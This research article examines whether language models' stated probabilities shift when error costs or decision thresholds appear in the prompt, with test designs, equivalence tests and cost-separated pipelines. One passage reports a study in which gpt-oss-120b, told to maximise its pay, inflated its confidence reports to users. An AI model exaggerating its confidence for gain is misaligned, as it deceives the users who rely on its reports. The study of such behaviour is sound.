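| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

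As with the triage referrals, the decisions alone can't show whether the costs changed the models' thresholds or their probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's self-assessed accuracy, but they inferred it from how often the model handed cases over, so the same ambiguity remains.

One of their follow-up tests comes closer to showing whether costs affect a written probability. They trained Qwen to write down the accuracy given in the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and then decide. When they removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%. The stated cost ratios varied, but the published results don't break down the invented figures by ratio, so readers can't check for an effect.

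*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) varies the stated score penalty for consulting an expert, but its analysis uses the same confidence estimate for each question whatever the penalty. Like the analysis of diagnostic penalties by Yamin and colleagues, it therefore assumes that the penalties do not change the model's confidence.

The clearest change in a stated probability comes from an experiment in which the model had a stake in the decision. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions, first on their own and then in a game. The user could solve the problem herself at a cost of .50 or pay the model .10 to do it. A correct solution was worth 1 to her, so she should hire the model if its chance of success was above 60%. They told the model that it was a strategic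 agent and should report whatever confidence would maximise its pay.

The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Its reports also became less informative, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points. This mainly shows that the model will exaggerate when its instructions make that worthwhile. It is not a clean test of policy dependence, because the game added a role, a payment and an instruction to seek that payment, as well as the user's costs.

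In a simpler version of the game, the prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 15% or 85%, so the model did not have to estimate it. The model could report only one of those two numbers, and it reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%. The researchers also varied the weight of the immediate fee relative to a later one. In situations where the user was willing to trust the model, exaggeration was 12 to 16 percentage points more common at the highest weight tested than at the next highest, although the stated chance of success was the same.

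Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the model's exaggerated reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest model. She would still suffer about 71% of that loss if she knew exactly how often the model exaggerates, because she couldn't tell whether a report of 85% referred to an easy task or a hard one.

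## How to test whether a reported probability is invariant

A reported probability is invariant if it stays the same when only the decision policy changes. Language models are unlikely to meet this standard exactly, because repeated calls with the same prompt give different numbers. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a shift would be harmless, then show that the policy's effect is smaller. Most of the effort goes into checking that a shift, or the lack of one, is due to the policy.

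### Fixing everything except the policy

The prompt should define the event so precisely that the penalties can't change its meaning. Kudum and colleagues defined failure as failing a fixed set of tests and told the reviewers to estimate only the probability of that. Without this instruction, a reviewer that reads about a heavy penalty might also count security flaws or poor style as failures, and its probability would refer to a different event.

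The evidence also has to stay the same. A model with access to tools might run more tests when errors are more serious, so researchers should collect the evidence once and show the model the same record under both policies. They should also state the base rate in every prompt. Software can then confirm that only the policy text differs within each matched pair of prompts.

The order of the calls matters because companies may update their models during an experiment. If all the equal-cost calls came first, an update halfway through could look like an effect of the policy. In the main code-review comparison, Kudum and colleagues mixed calls under the two policies, and no reviewer received more than ten in a row under the same policy.

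Researchers should also decide in advance what to do with unusable responses. In the safety-judging experiment by Weng and colleagues, 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's responses to reworded rubrics were in a broken format. The excess rate of changed verdicts was 7.6% when these responses were left out and 26.6% when each was counted as a changed verdict.

### Repeated calls

Each prompt needs at least two calls under each policy to show how much the reported probability varies by chance. Yamin and colleagues gave each repeated call its own random seed (the number that starts the random choices), because their software returns identical text whenever the prompt and seed are the same.

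Repeated runs are needed even with a model's randomness setting at zero, since some of the safety judges still gave inconsistent verdicts on 5% to 7% of identical runs. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relies on single runs at that setting and names the unmeasured variation as the main remaining threat to its estimates. A few repeats per case can be enough to measure the average noise. When Weng and colleagues went from three runs to six, their noise estimates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

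*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a broader noise floor than the variation between identical calls. Its prompts list a series of coin tosses in four equivalent wordings, and the variation between wordings sets the floor. If a policy effect exceeds the variation between identical calls but not the variation between wordings, it is real but no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. A company that always uses the same prompt only needs to compare the policy effect with the variation between identical calls. If its teams write their own prompts, it also needs to compare the effect with the variation between wordings.

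### Two controls

As in the code-review experiment, the test needs a positive control, a change that should move the probability. The base rate is a good choice because its correct effect is known. Lowering the stated rate from .50 to .10 divides the odds by nine, so every estimate should fall by ln 9, or about 2.2, on the log-odds scale. An average fall of 1.1 would mean that the model had made half the correct adjustment.

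Researchers could reweight the code-review results to test whether the new estimates were accurate, not only whether they moved in the right direction. Counting each passing patch 1.8 times and each failing patch 0.2 times would make failures 10% of the total. Researchers could then compare the low-base-rate estimates with these weighted outcomes. Like Elkan's correction, this assumes that failing patches look the same whether they are common or rare.

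New evidence could also serve as a positive control, but it is less dependable. Kudum and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Mistral responded in opposite directions to the same WARNING and CLEAR cards.

The other control is a placebo, a change that should not move the probability. Yamin and colleagues wrote sentences that could serve as placebos, though they used them to test whether models notice missing information. They replaced the statement of how bad an error would be with an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as "Going uninsured adds 4 forms to the case file." They don't report separately how much these sentences moved the estimates.

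In code review, the placebo should also look like the printed threshold, because a twelve-digit decimal might attract attention whatever it refers to. The prompt could give the patch's archive number as 0.500000000000 in one version and 0.090909090909 in the other. If the reported probability falls as much with the second archive number as it does under the 10:1 policy, the model is probably reacting to the number rather than its meaning.

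Irrelevant text can change a model's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a safety rubric, 2.5% of Gemini's verdicts and 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's changed, although much of the second figure may be noise. A researcher who added penalties to the rubric without running a placebo could mistake such changes for a reaction to the penalties.

### Separating the costs, the threshold and the request for an action

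The code-review data can't separate the effects of the costs, the threshold and the request for an action. The risk-only prompts don't help, because they left out the base rate and the monitor's card as well as the policy. Kudum and colleagues recommend a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the possible causes so that researchers can estimate the effect of each.

Each prompt would have a line for the costs and a line for the threshold. Each line would contain either the real information or an irrelevant sentence of the same length with the same numbers. The prompt would ask for either a probability alone or a probability and an action. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 layouts, each with an equal-cost version and a 10:1 version, for 16 prompts per case. In the layouts with neither costs nor a threshold, the two versions differ only in their irrelevant numbers, so they serve as the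 placebo.

The invented results below show how the average probability might change, in percentage points, from the equal-cost version to the 10:1 version.

| Policy information in the prompt | Probability only | Probability and action |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0 | 0 |
| Costs | −1 | −3 |
| Threshold | −4 | −6 |
| Costs and threshold | −5 | −9 |

Here the threshold affects the estimates more than the costs do. Adding the threshold lowers them by 4 points when the prompt asks only for a probability and by 6 when it also asks for an action. Adding the costs lowers them by 1 and 3 points, respectively. Asking for an action therefore increases the combined effect from 5 points to 9. A company with these results could remove two-thirds of the 9-point shift by deleting the threshold from the prompt that asks for both a probability and an action.

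The pattern would also help identify the mechanism. Anchoring on any number in the prompt should produce a shift in the first row. Copying the threshold should affect only the last two rows, and the reported probability should equal the threshold exactly. If the model chooses an action first and then a matching probability, most of the shift should be in the right-hand column, although a model might consider an action even when not asked for one. A shift in the left-hand column when only the costs appear would suggest that the model treats them as evidence.

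Smolin and Wilder wrote matched prompts that state one decision rule in different ways. In one version, the model should act if the chance of the event is at least 33%. In another, missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet at 2:1. All three should lead to the same decision. Smolin and Wilder ask only for a decision in these prompts, but researchers could also ask for a probability. The bet is the least suitable version because the odds could be evidence of how likely the event is.

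### Two ways to remove the noise

Let M be the average size of the change between two policies, ignoring its direction, and R the average size of the change between two calls with the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues subtract one from the other:

excess = M − R.

Yamin and colleagues subtract the squares and take the square root, which is called subtraction in quadrature:

excess = √(M² − R²),

or zero if R is larger than M. Neither group applied the second formula to the code-review data, but the published averages are enough to do so. The last column of the table contains the results of that calculation.

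| Reviewer | M, equal costs to 10:1 | R, same prompt | Simple subtraction | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .174 | .154 | .020 | .081 |
| Grok | .090 | .052 | .038 | .073 |
| Mistral | .114 | .046 | .068 | .104 |
| GPT/Codex | .154 | .105 | .049 | .113 |

The choice of formula changes both the size of the effects and the ranking of the models. Mistral has the largest excess under simple subtraction, and GPT/Codex has the largest under subtraction in quadrature.

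The two formulas make different assumptions about how the policy and the noise combine. Suppose the policy moves an estimate by 3 points on average and noise moves it by 4. They sometimes push in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the average total movement is less than 7 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, it is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Subtracting in quadrature then recovers the policy's 3 points, because √(5² − 4²) = 3, while simple subtraction gives 5 − 4 = 1. Simple subtraction would be right if the policy and the noise affected different cases and so never cancelled.

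Yamin and colleagues calculate their noise floor from two spreads. One, σ_C, is the standard deviation of repeated reports when the prompt contains a decision problem. The other, σ_A, is the standard deviation of reports without one. Since they average five reports without a decision problem, the floor is

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The factor √(2/π), about .80, converts the standard deviation of a normal distribution centred on zero into an average absolute value. In code review, each side of the comparison is a single call. If both prompts have the same noise standard deviation, σ, the floor is √(2/π) × √(2σ²). This is also the expected absolute change between two calls with the same prompt, so R can serve as the floor in the table.

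Both formulas can understate a real effect or report one that doesn't exist. Suppose the policy lowers every estimate by exactly 5 points and the noise is normally distributed and as large as GPT/Codex's. Simple subtraction would then give an excess of less than 1 point, and quadrature would give about 4. Now suppose the policy has no effect on the typical answer, but repeated reports have a standard deviation of 5 points under equal costs and 10 points under the 10:1 policy. A researcher who repeated only the equal-cost calls would find an excess of about 3 points by simple subtraction and 7 by quadrature. Repeating the calls under both policies avoids this error.

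DeepSeek's quadrature result of .081 needs particular caution and is not evidence that the policy affected DeepSeek more than Grok. Its 95% interval under simple subtraction includes zero, and on the quadrature scale that interval runs from roughly zero to .15. Taking a square root also makes small differences look large when the noise is high. With a noise floor of .154, a measured excess of 1 point becomes almost 6 points.

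Yamin and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures, describing the floor as a reference and saying that subtracting it can't recover the true distortion. Their models often gave round numbers, and about half of the repeated short answers were identical, so the noise was not really normally distributed. The changes in DeepSeek's reports don't look normally distributed either, since many reports stayed exactly the same when the policy changed and the rest moved a long way.

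With two calls under each policy, researchers can estimate the typical size of a shift without assuming normally distributed noise. For each case, they subtract the first equal-cost report from the first 10:1 report, do the same with the second reports, and multiply the two differences. If a patch's risk goes from .30 to .20 in the first pair and from .40 to .25 in the second, the product is (−.10) × (−.15) = .015. A real shift tends to give both differences the same sign, which makes the product positive. Products that come from random changes average out to zero over many cases. The average product therefore estimates the mean squared shift, and its square root estimates the typical size of a shift. The calls must be independent, but the noise can have any distribution and can differ between policies.

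### Showing that a shift is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that a probability is invariant. It measures how surprising the data would be if the policy had no effect. A non-significant result may mean that the effect is tiny, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect a large one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result.

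In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the average shift is large enough to matter. Researchers first set a margin, the smallest shift that would matter. With a margin of 2 percentage points, they test whether they can reject an average fall of 2 points or more, and then do the same for an average rise. If they can reject both, they conclude that the average shift is within the margin. This procedure is called two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, it is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the average shift lies between −.02 and +.02.

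Assuming normally distributed error, the 90% interval for Grok's average shift on the controlled panel would be about −.023 to +.025. Grok would therefore pass with a margin of .03 but fail with a margin of .02. If researchers chose .03 after seeing these figures, the pass would be very weak evidence of invariance.

A shift can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, so each model's results in the two languages still counted as equivalent.

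Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend that researchers state and justify the margin, and suggest asking what size of result would change a decision. For probabilities, the error costs provide an answer. Suppose a reviewer's original estimate is correct, and a change of policy lowers it just enough to turn a rejection into an approval. The extra expected loss on that patch is at most

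(C_FA + C_FR) × the size of the shift.

Under the 10:1 policy, a shift of .02 can add at most 11 × .02 = .22 to the expected loss on a patch, about a fifth of the loss from rejecting a good one. If both errors have a loss of 1, the shift can add at most .04. An organisation that expects to use very unequal losses needs a narrower margin.

The margin should also be narrow enough to exclude a system that clearly differs. The workflow paper used a 5-point margin on 635 paired results. One system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best version of GPT-4.1 would have needed a 12-point margin to pass. GPT-4.1's failure is better evidence that the margin was not too generous than that the successful result was not due to low statistical power, as the paper argues, because a lack of data makes an equivalence test harder to pass. In a test of invariance, the base-rate control can provide the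 same check on the margin, because the shift it causes should fall well outside it.

### How many cases the test needs

If the true average shift is zero, Lakens' approximation gives the number of pairs as

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × (SD / margin)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the changes within pairs. The z values come from the normal distribution. For a test at the 5% level with 90% power (a 90% chance of showing equivalence when the true shift is zero), both are 1.645. With a standard deviation of .15 and a margin of .02, the formula gives

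n = 3.29² × 7.5² ≈ 609,

so the test needs about 610 independent pairs. Halving the margin to .01 would raise this to about 2,440. If the true shift is .01 instead of zero, a margin of .02 requires about 1,930 pairs, because the result has only half as much room before it reaches the limit.

The published intervals from the controlled panel suggest that .15 is a reasonable guess for some models but not all. Based on those intervals, a margin of .02 would require about 570 pairs for Mistral, 880 for Grok and GPT/Codex, and 2,100 for DeepSeek. The experiment had 160 pairs per model. These estimates assume that new pairs would be related to one another in the same way as the old ones, which came from only 33 projects. Two patches for the same issue share most of their evidence, so they provide less information than two independent cases.

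Extra calls on the same cases cannot replace new cases. If all the variation were noise, averaging two calls per prompt would halve the number of cases needed, but not the total number of calls. If some of the variation comes from real differences between cases, repeats help even less. Researchers need some repeats to measure the noise, but should use their remaining calls on new cases.

With 610 cases, 16 prompts and two calls per prompt, the full factorial design needs 19,520 calls for each model, compared with 3,948 per reviewer in the code-review experiment. Running the main comparison on every case and the other layouts on a random subset would require fewer calls.

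### Opposite movements and changed actions

An average can stay stable, as Grok's did, while individual cases change a lot. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.54% only in the second. In 145 other comparisons, a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet in 128 of them it got different questions right.

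Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the two versions are equivalent within 2 points. That figure is probably too low. The formula is meant to give 80% power, but it uses β where Lakens uses β/2, so it doesn't account for the chance that either of the two tests could fail. With 2,730 problems, the real power would be about 60%. Lakens' formula gives about 3,780 problems.

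Grok's average shift would pass with a margin of .03, but Grok would fail if the same margin applied to individual movement, where its excess was .038 under simple subtraction. A test of invariance should therefore have three margins, for example:

- The average probability shifts by no more than 2 points in either direction.
- Individual probabilities move by no more than 3 points beyond the noise, on average.
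- The share of actions that change is no more than 2 percentage points above the share that changes between repeated calls.

The last two need only an upper limit, since less movement is always better. To count changed actions, researchers apply the same rule in software to the probabilities from both prompts. They should try several thresholds, because the same shift in probability can reverse the decision at one threshold but not at another.

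If a model has to stay within all three margins, researchers can run each test at the 5% level without a further correction for multiple testing. A model that truly exceeds one of the margins has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all three is also at most 5%.

Weng and colleagues set such a margin in advance, treating an excess of more than 5% of changed verdicts as practically important. But their main test was whether the excess was above zero. GPT-5.4-mini's excess of 1.1% was not significant, which doesn't by itself show that the judge is invariant. To show that, the upper end of the excess's confidence interval would have to be below 5%.

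### Carrying a correction from one policy to another

If researchers know the outcomes, they can also test whether a reported probability keeps the same meaning under different policies. They fit a calibration correction to reports the model made under one policy, then apply it unchanged to reports made under another. If the reports are invariant, the correction should calibrate both sets about equally well.

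The table applies this check to the first section's imaginary model, which doubles every risk under equal costs and halves it under the 10:1 policy. Dividing the equal-cost risks by two corrects them.

| Reports | Group A (true risk 10%) | Group B (true risk 30%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, corrected | 10% | 30% | .150 |
| 10:1, uncorrected | 5% | 15% | .163 |
| 10:1, with the equal-cost correction | 2.5% | 7.5% | .178 |
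| 10:1, with its own correction | 10% | 30% | .150 |

Under the 10:1 policy, using the borrowed correction is worse than using no correction. The difference between the last two rows (.028 before rounding) measures the harm from assuming that a reported probability means the same thing under both policies.

Researchers should fit the corrections on one set of cases and compare them on another, using the same test cases for both policies. Otherwise, a difference in the mix of cases could look like a failure to transfer. In code review, all patches from the same project should stay in the same set. Kudum and colleagues fitted corrections only for their risk-only prompts, but they have published all their responses, so anyone could run this check on the 400 matched pairs by splitting them by project.

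The calibrated but policy-dependent model from the first section would pass the transfer test because it needs no correction under either policy. The other tests are therefore still necessary after a successful transfer.

### Applying the test elsewhere

Outside code review, finding a reliable outcome is often harder than writing the prompts. For safety judging, the ASSEBench benchmark has 1,476 records of agents' actions that people labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The prompt has to contain the standard that produced the label, and the rubric's rule for doubtful cases must also stay fixed.

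Smolin and Wilder's kidney-disease task avoids the problem of outcomes that depend on treatment, because it uses data from a national health survey and the model's decisions can't affect who has the disease. But it tests screening rather than predictions of whether a patient will deteriorate. Experimenters who vary the number of free beds should tell the model that the number was chosen at random, since a full hospital might otherwise suggest an outbreak.

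In reward modelling, the test applies to prompted judges, because an ordinary reward model does not take the policy as input. In deferral, researchers should save the model's answer before mentioning any costs to it, so that the confidence it reports always refers to the same answer.

| Use | Event | Hold fixed | Vary | Usable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judging | The reply or action breaks the stated rubric | The text, the full rubric and the base rate | The penalties for missing unsafe content and for blocking safe content | The majority label from trained people who applied the same rubric |
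| Fraud screening | The payment is fraudulent | The payment, its amount, any past examples and the base rate | The losses from missed fraud and from refusing an honest customer | Later fraud reports on past payments, including a random sample that the bank would normally have blocked |
| Triage | The patient needs emergency care, by a written definition | The patient's record, the definition and the base rate | The penalty for a missed emergency or, separately, the number of free beds | The majority judgement of doctors who read the same record without seeing the policy |
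| Reward modelling | People prefer answer A to answer B, or a program passes its tests | The question, the answers and their order | The penalty for choosing a bad answer or, separately, the number of competing answers | New human choices between the same answers, or the test results |
| Deferral | The model's saved answer is correct | The question and the saved answer | The cost of a handover or, separately, the length of the queue | An answer key or an independent expert's check |

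## Keeping the decision policy out of the estimate

The simplest way to stop error costs from influencing a probability is to leave them out of the prompt and apply them afterwards in software. Kudum and colleagues built a code review system that does this. Under the 10:1 policy, it avoided the heavy losses of the reviewers whose prompts included the costs, but only because it rejected every patch.

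### The separated pipeline

The pipeline works in four steps:

1. The reviewer answers the risk-only prompt, which contains the issue, the patch and the surrounding code.
2. Software calibrates the reviewer's probability, using patches with known test results.
3. The monitor scores the same patch separately, and software combines the two scores.
4. Software compares the result with the threshold that the costs imply, then approves or rejects the patch.

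One formula handles both the calibration and the combination. Let r be the reviewer's probability and m the monitor's. The software limits both to the range from .001 to .999 and converts them to log-odds, z_R = ln(r / (1 − r)) and z_M = ln(m / (1 − m)). The combined probability is

p = σ(β₀ + β_R z_R + β_M z_M),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With β₀ = 0, β_R = .5 and a monitor score of 50%, for example, a reviewer's report of 20% becomes 33%. A weight below 1 suits a reviewer whose reports are too extreme. If two scores largely repeat each other, fitting their weights together also stops the software from counting the same evidence twice.

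Kudum and colleagues fitted the weights on 160 issues and fixed them before testing the pipeline on 200 issues from other projects. The table gives the loss per issue under equal costs.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's score, calibrated | Monitor's score, calibrated | Both scores | Patches accepted with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .985 | .830 | .800 | 64.0% |
| Grok | .860 | .830 | .820 | 62.0% |
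| Mistral | .910 | .830 | .850 | 67.5% |
| GPT/Codex | .695 | .830 | .690 | 57.5% |

Adding the monitor to the calibrated reviewer lowered the loss by an average of .0725 per issue (95% interval .0285 to .1167). The pipeline accepted about 58% to 68% of the patches. Neither system in this comparison shows the reviewer any costs, so the gain comes from the monitor, not from keeping the policy out of the prompt. For the three weaker reviewers, the monitor's probabilities were slightly more accurate alone than combined with the reviewer's.

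To isolate the effect of separation, we can compare the joint prompt with a version of the pipeline that also receives only the monitor's WARNING or CLEAR card. Under equal costs, the average loss was about .83 for the joint prompt and .80 for this pipeline. DeepSeek and Mistral did better with the pipeline, Grok did worse, and GPT/Codex did equally well with both. The pipeline also had the advantage of learning from 320 patches with known results, so separation itself may have contributed very little when the costs were equal.

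Under the 10:1 policy, every version of the pipeline rejected every patch, for a loss of exactly 1 per issue. The reviewers' own actions had led to losses between 1.365 and 3.740. Separating the policy from the estimate prevented the extra loss, but a program that rejected every patch without reading it would have had the same loss as the pipeline.

Removing the costs from the prompt can't help a reviewer tell good patches from bad ones, and the evidence here was too weak to justify any approvals. Since half of the patches fail, an approval needs evidence that is more than ten times as likely for a passing patch as for a failing one. A CLEAR card was only about 1.4 times as likely for a passing patch (65%) as for a failing one (45.5%). It lowers the risk of failure from 50% to about 41%, far above the 9.1% threshold for approval. Even under equal costs, the published losses imply that 37%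 to 44% of the patches the full pipeline accepted were bad, compared with 50% of all patches.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) shows how much the number of automatic decisions depends on the quality of the scores. Software chose a cutoff that kept the error rate among accepted decisions to at most 5%, with 90% confidence. The same hosted model could then accept 52.8% of its decisions when recognising what users wanted, but only 8.3% on another task.

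Kudum and colleagues suggest that a joint prompt might work in place of separate calls if the model has to commit to a risk estimate before it sees the costs. They would require such a prompt to pass the same stability tests.

### Updating a probability in code

Software can also update the probability when new evidence arrives. In the first section's example, a warning that is 80% reliable multiplies the odds of failure by .80/.20 = 4 and raises a 20% risk to 50%. A CLEAR card from the same monitor divides the odds by 4, which lowers the risk to about 5.9%. The software would consider costs only after this update, when the 10:1 policy would lead it to reject the patch after a warning and approve it after a CLEAR card.

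Kudum and colleagues compared this coded update with having the reviewer itself take the card into account. Both methods used the same card and the same stated reliability, which was 55%, 80% or 95%. They calculated the expected Brier score over both possible cards, so a lucky draw could not favour either method. Positive numbers in the table mean the coded update was more accurate.

| Reviewer | 55% reliable | 80% reliable | 95% reliable |
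|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .013 | .055 | .212 |
| Grok | .006 | .054 | .093 |
| Mistral | .003 | .002 | .003 |
| GPT/Codex | −.003 | .046 | .009 |

The coded update did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with an average improvement of .041. More than half of the total improvement came from DeepSeek, which on average reported a lower risk after a WARNING card than after a CLEAR card. Mistral adjusted its estimates in the right direction, so they needed little correction.

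The calculation is only as accurate as the stated reliability, which was correct by design in this experiment. The real monitor was much less reliable. On the test patches, its WARNING card should raise a 20% risk to only about 28%. On one of the two calibration sets, the same card should raise it to about 22%. A company that assumed 80% reliability would wrongly report 50% in both cases.

The fixed multiplier is also appropriate only if the monitor adds new evidence. If the reviewer has already scored a patch lower because of a missing safety check, and the monitor warns about the same thing, multiplying the odds counts that flaw twice. The pipeline's fitted weights are safer here because they reflect how much the two scores overlap.

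### Applying the decision rule outside the model

RiskEval, the exam experiment with penalties of up to 100 points, shows the effect of having software apply the correct rule to poorly calibrated probabilities. Wang and colleagues counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold implied by the penalty, and otherwise treated the model as having abstained. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties.

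| Model | Model's own decisions | Rule applied to its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −.517 | −.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −.537 | −.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −.688 | −.004 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | −.862 | −.295 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −.790 | −.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models in the study, but none reached zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. When the averages include the lower penalties, only Gemini-3-Flash scores above zero, at .005.

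The rule allows an answer only when the expected score is at least zero, so it would not lose points on average if the model's confidence were calibrated. The negative scores therefore suggest overconfidence. With a penalty of 10, the rule lets a model answer when its stated confidence is 95%, but if the model is right only 30% of the time, it loses 6.7 points per question on average. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its confidence was usually too low for the rule to let it answer. On the easy GSM8K problems, however, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because its stated confidence averaged only 81%, even though it was nearly always right.

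RiskEval took only the choice of action away from the model, and its prompts for confidence still included the penalty. Wang and colleagues also did not recalibrate the reported confidences. The code-review pipeline kept the penalty out of its confidence prompts and recalibrated the reports, which helps explain why it never lost more than it would have by rejecting everything.

Emergency triage is a more promising use of an external rule because the models were good at ranking patients. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability without mentioning costs. The models gave a random clear emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency about 95% to 99% of the time, but most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

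Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could review a modest sample of local cases and let software find the cutoff with the lowest cost. If a model doubles every risk, the software would choose a cutoff twice as high. If the hospital later changes its costs, it can use the same cases to choose a new cutoff without running the model again. This works only while the model ranks patients well and its scores keep the same relationship to outcomes. The code reviewers ranked the failing patch in each pair as riskier only 55% to 74% of the time, so a better cutoff could help them much less.

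An external rule also avoids the effects of wording on a model's decisions. When Smolin and Wilder stated the same decision rule in different ways, weaker models switched actions at different levels of belief, and often needed more confidence before accepting a bet. The strongest models showed little of this. Their stated probabilities also predicted their decisions well, so a rule that uses those numbers should lose little of the information the models would have used. A single report from a weak model summarizes that information less well.

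### Training models to keep their first estimate

Sometimes the payoffs can't be kept out of the prompt, such as when a user describes them in the same message as the case. The fine-tuning method in Yamin and colleagues' 20-dataset study is meant to keep a model's estimate stable even then, by training the model to repeat the estimate it gave before it saw any payoffs.

Without written reasoning, this training cut the movement beyond noise from .16–.24 to .02–.12. To see whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training and trained eight versions of each model, each without two of the eight ways of framing the payoffs. Keeping the probability stable and choosing the right action turned out to transfer differently:

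| | New framings | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in the probability beyond noise | At most .02 higher | Two to three times as high |
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability | 16% to 43% when training included no similar framing | Within 3 percentage points of familiar subjects, or lower |

A model trained on loans and student records may still change its estimate when it sees the payoffs for a medical decision. New payoff descriptions, by contrast, hardly affect its estimates but often lead it to choose the wrong action. An organisation could deal with these wrong choices by using only the model's probability and applying the costs in code.

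Training with written reasoning had mixed effects on the stability of the estimates. It reduced how much they moved in the four smaller models. In Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B, the estimates were already fairly stable with step-by-step reasoning, and training sometimes made them less stable. On familiar framings, training did make decisions very consistent with the stated probabilities. In three of the six models, decisions contradicted those probabilities less than 2% of the time.

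Yamin and colleagues also trained models to recognise when a prompt leaves out an error cost. Before training, models answering without reasoning identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases, and the smallest Gemma model did so in 85%. The most successful system overall used two trained models, one to check whether the prompt gave both costs and another to make the decision only if it did. For five of the six model sizes, this system handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly, more than any single model did.

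If software can remove the costs from the prompt, it can obtain the first estimate directly and doesn't need this training.

### Closer inspection when the stakes are high

A possible objection to the separated design is that people should examine a case more carefully when mistakes are more serious. If a reviewer rereads a patch because of the 10:1 penalty and finds a bug, the reviewer's estimate should change.

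Careful inspection should also make estimates more accurate. If a patch has a 20% risk and the check is 80% reliable, the check will give a warning 32% of the time, which raises the estimated risk to 50%. The other 68% of the time, the estimate falls to 5.9%. The average estimate stays at .32 × .50 + .68 × .059 = .20, but the expected Brier score improves from .160 to .118.

In code review, the Brier score worsened for all four reviewers under the 10:1 policy, by .0323 on average (95% interval .0207 to .0437). The reviewers had no tools for collecting new evidence, and any extra effort they put into the task did not make their probabilities more accurate. Three of the four reviewers' average estimates also fell, though closer inspection shouldn't shift a calibrated reviewer's average in a predictable direction.

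The possible losses can still determine how much evidence to collect. For the same patch, the table gives the expected loss with and without the check, excluding any loss from running the check.

| Policy | Without the check | With the check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | .20 | .20 | 0 |
| 10:1 | .80 | .56 | .24 |

Under equal costs, the check is worth nothing because approving the patch is at least as good as rejecting it whatever the result. Under the 10:1 policy, the check can save money by identifying patches that are safe enough to approve. A well-designed system would therefore run the check only under the 10:1 policy, then add the result to the evidence and ask for a new estimate in a prompt without costs. The estimate then changes because of the check's result, which anyone can look up later.

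### Predictors tuned to the decision

The other objection is that a model trained for a particular decision may serve a company better than one trained to be accurate in general. Researchers call this decision-focused learning. Ordinary training gives errors of the same size the same weight. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) points out that a small error near a decision boundary can change the chosen action, while *PolyStepOR* (2026) notes that a large error elsewhere may change nothing.

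Suppose two models estimate the risks of two patches whose true risks are 5% and 60%. The last two columns give the extra expected loss that each model's errors cause.

| | Estimate for the 5% patch | Estimate for the 60% patch | Mean squared error | Extra loss, bad approvals cost 10 times as much | Extra loss, bad rejections cost 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 60% | .002 | .45 | 0 |
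| Model B | 5% | 85% | .031 | 0 | .60 |

Model A is more accurate overall, but its 12% estimate for the safer patch is above the 10:1 policy's threshold of 9.1%, so the policy wrongly rejects that patch. Model B makes a much larger error on the other patch, but its estimates still lead to the correct decision on both. A company that will always use the 10:1 policy should prefer model B.

If the company later decides that rejecting a good patch is three times as bad as approving a bad one, the threshold rises to 75%. Model B now wrongly rejects the 60% patch, while model A gets both decisions right. The company would have to retrain model B for the new policy, but would only need to change the threshold for model A. The company also couldn't safely give model B's scores to a team that weighs the two errors differently.

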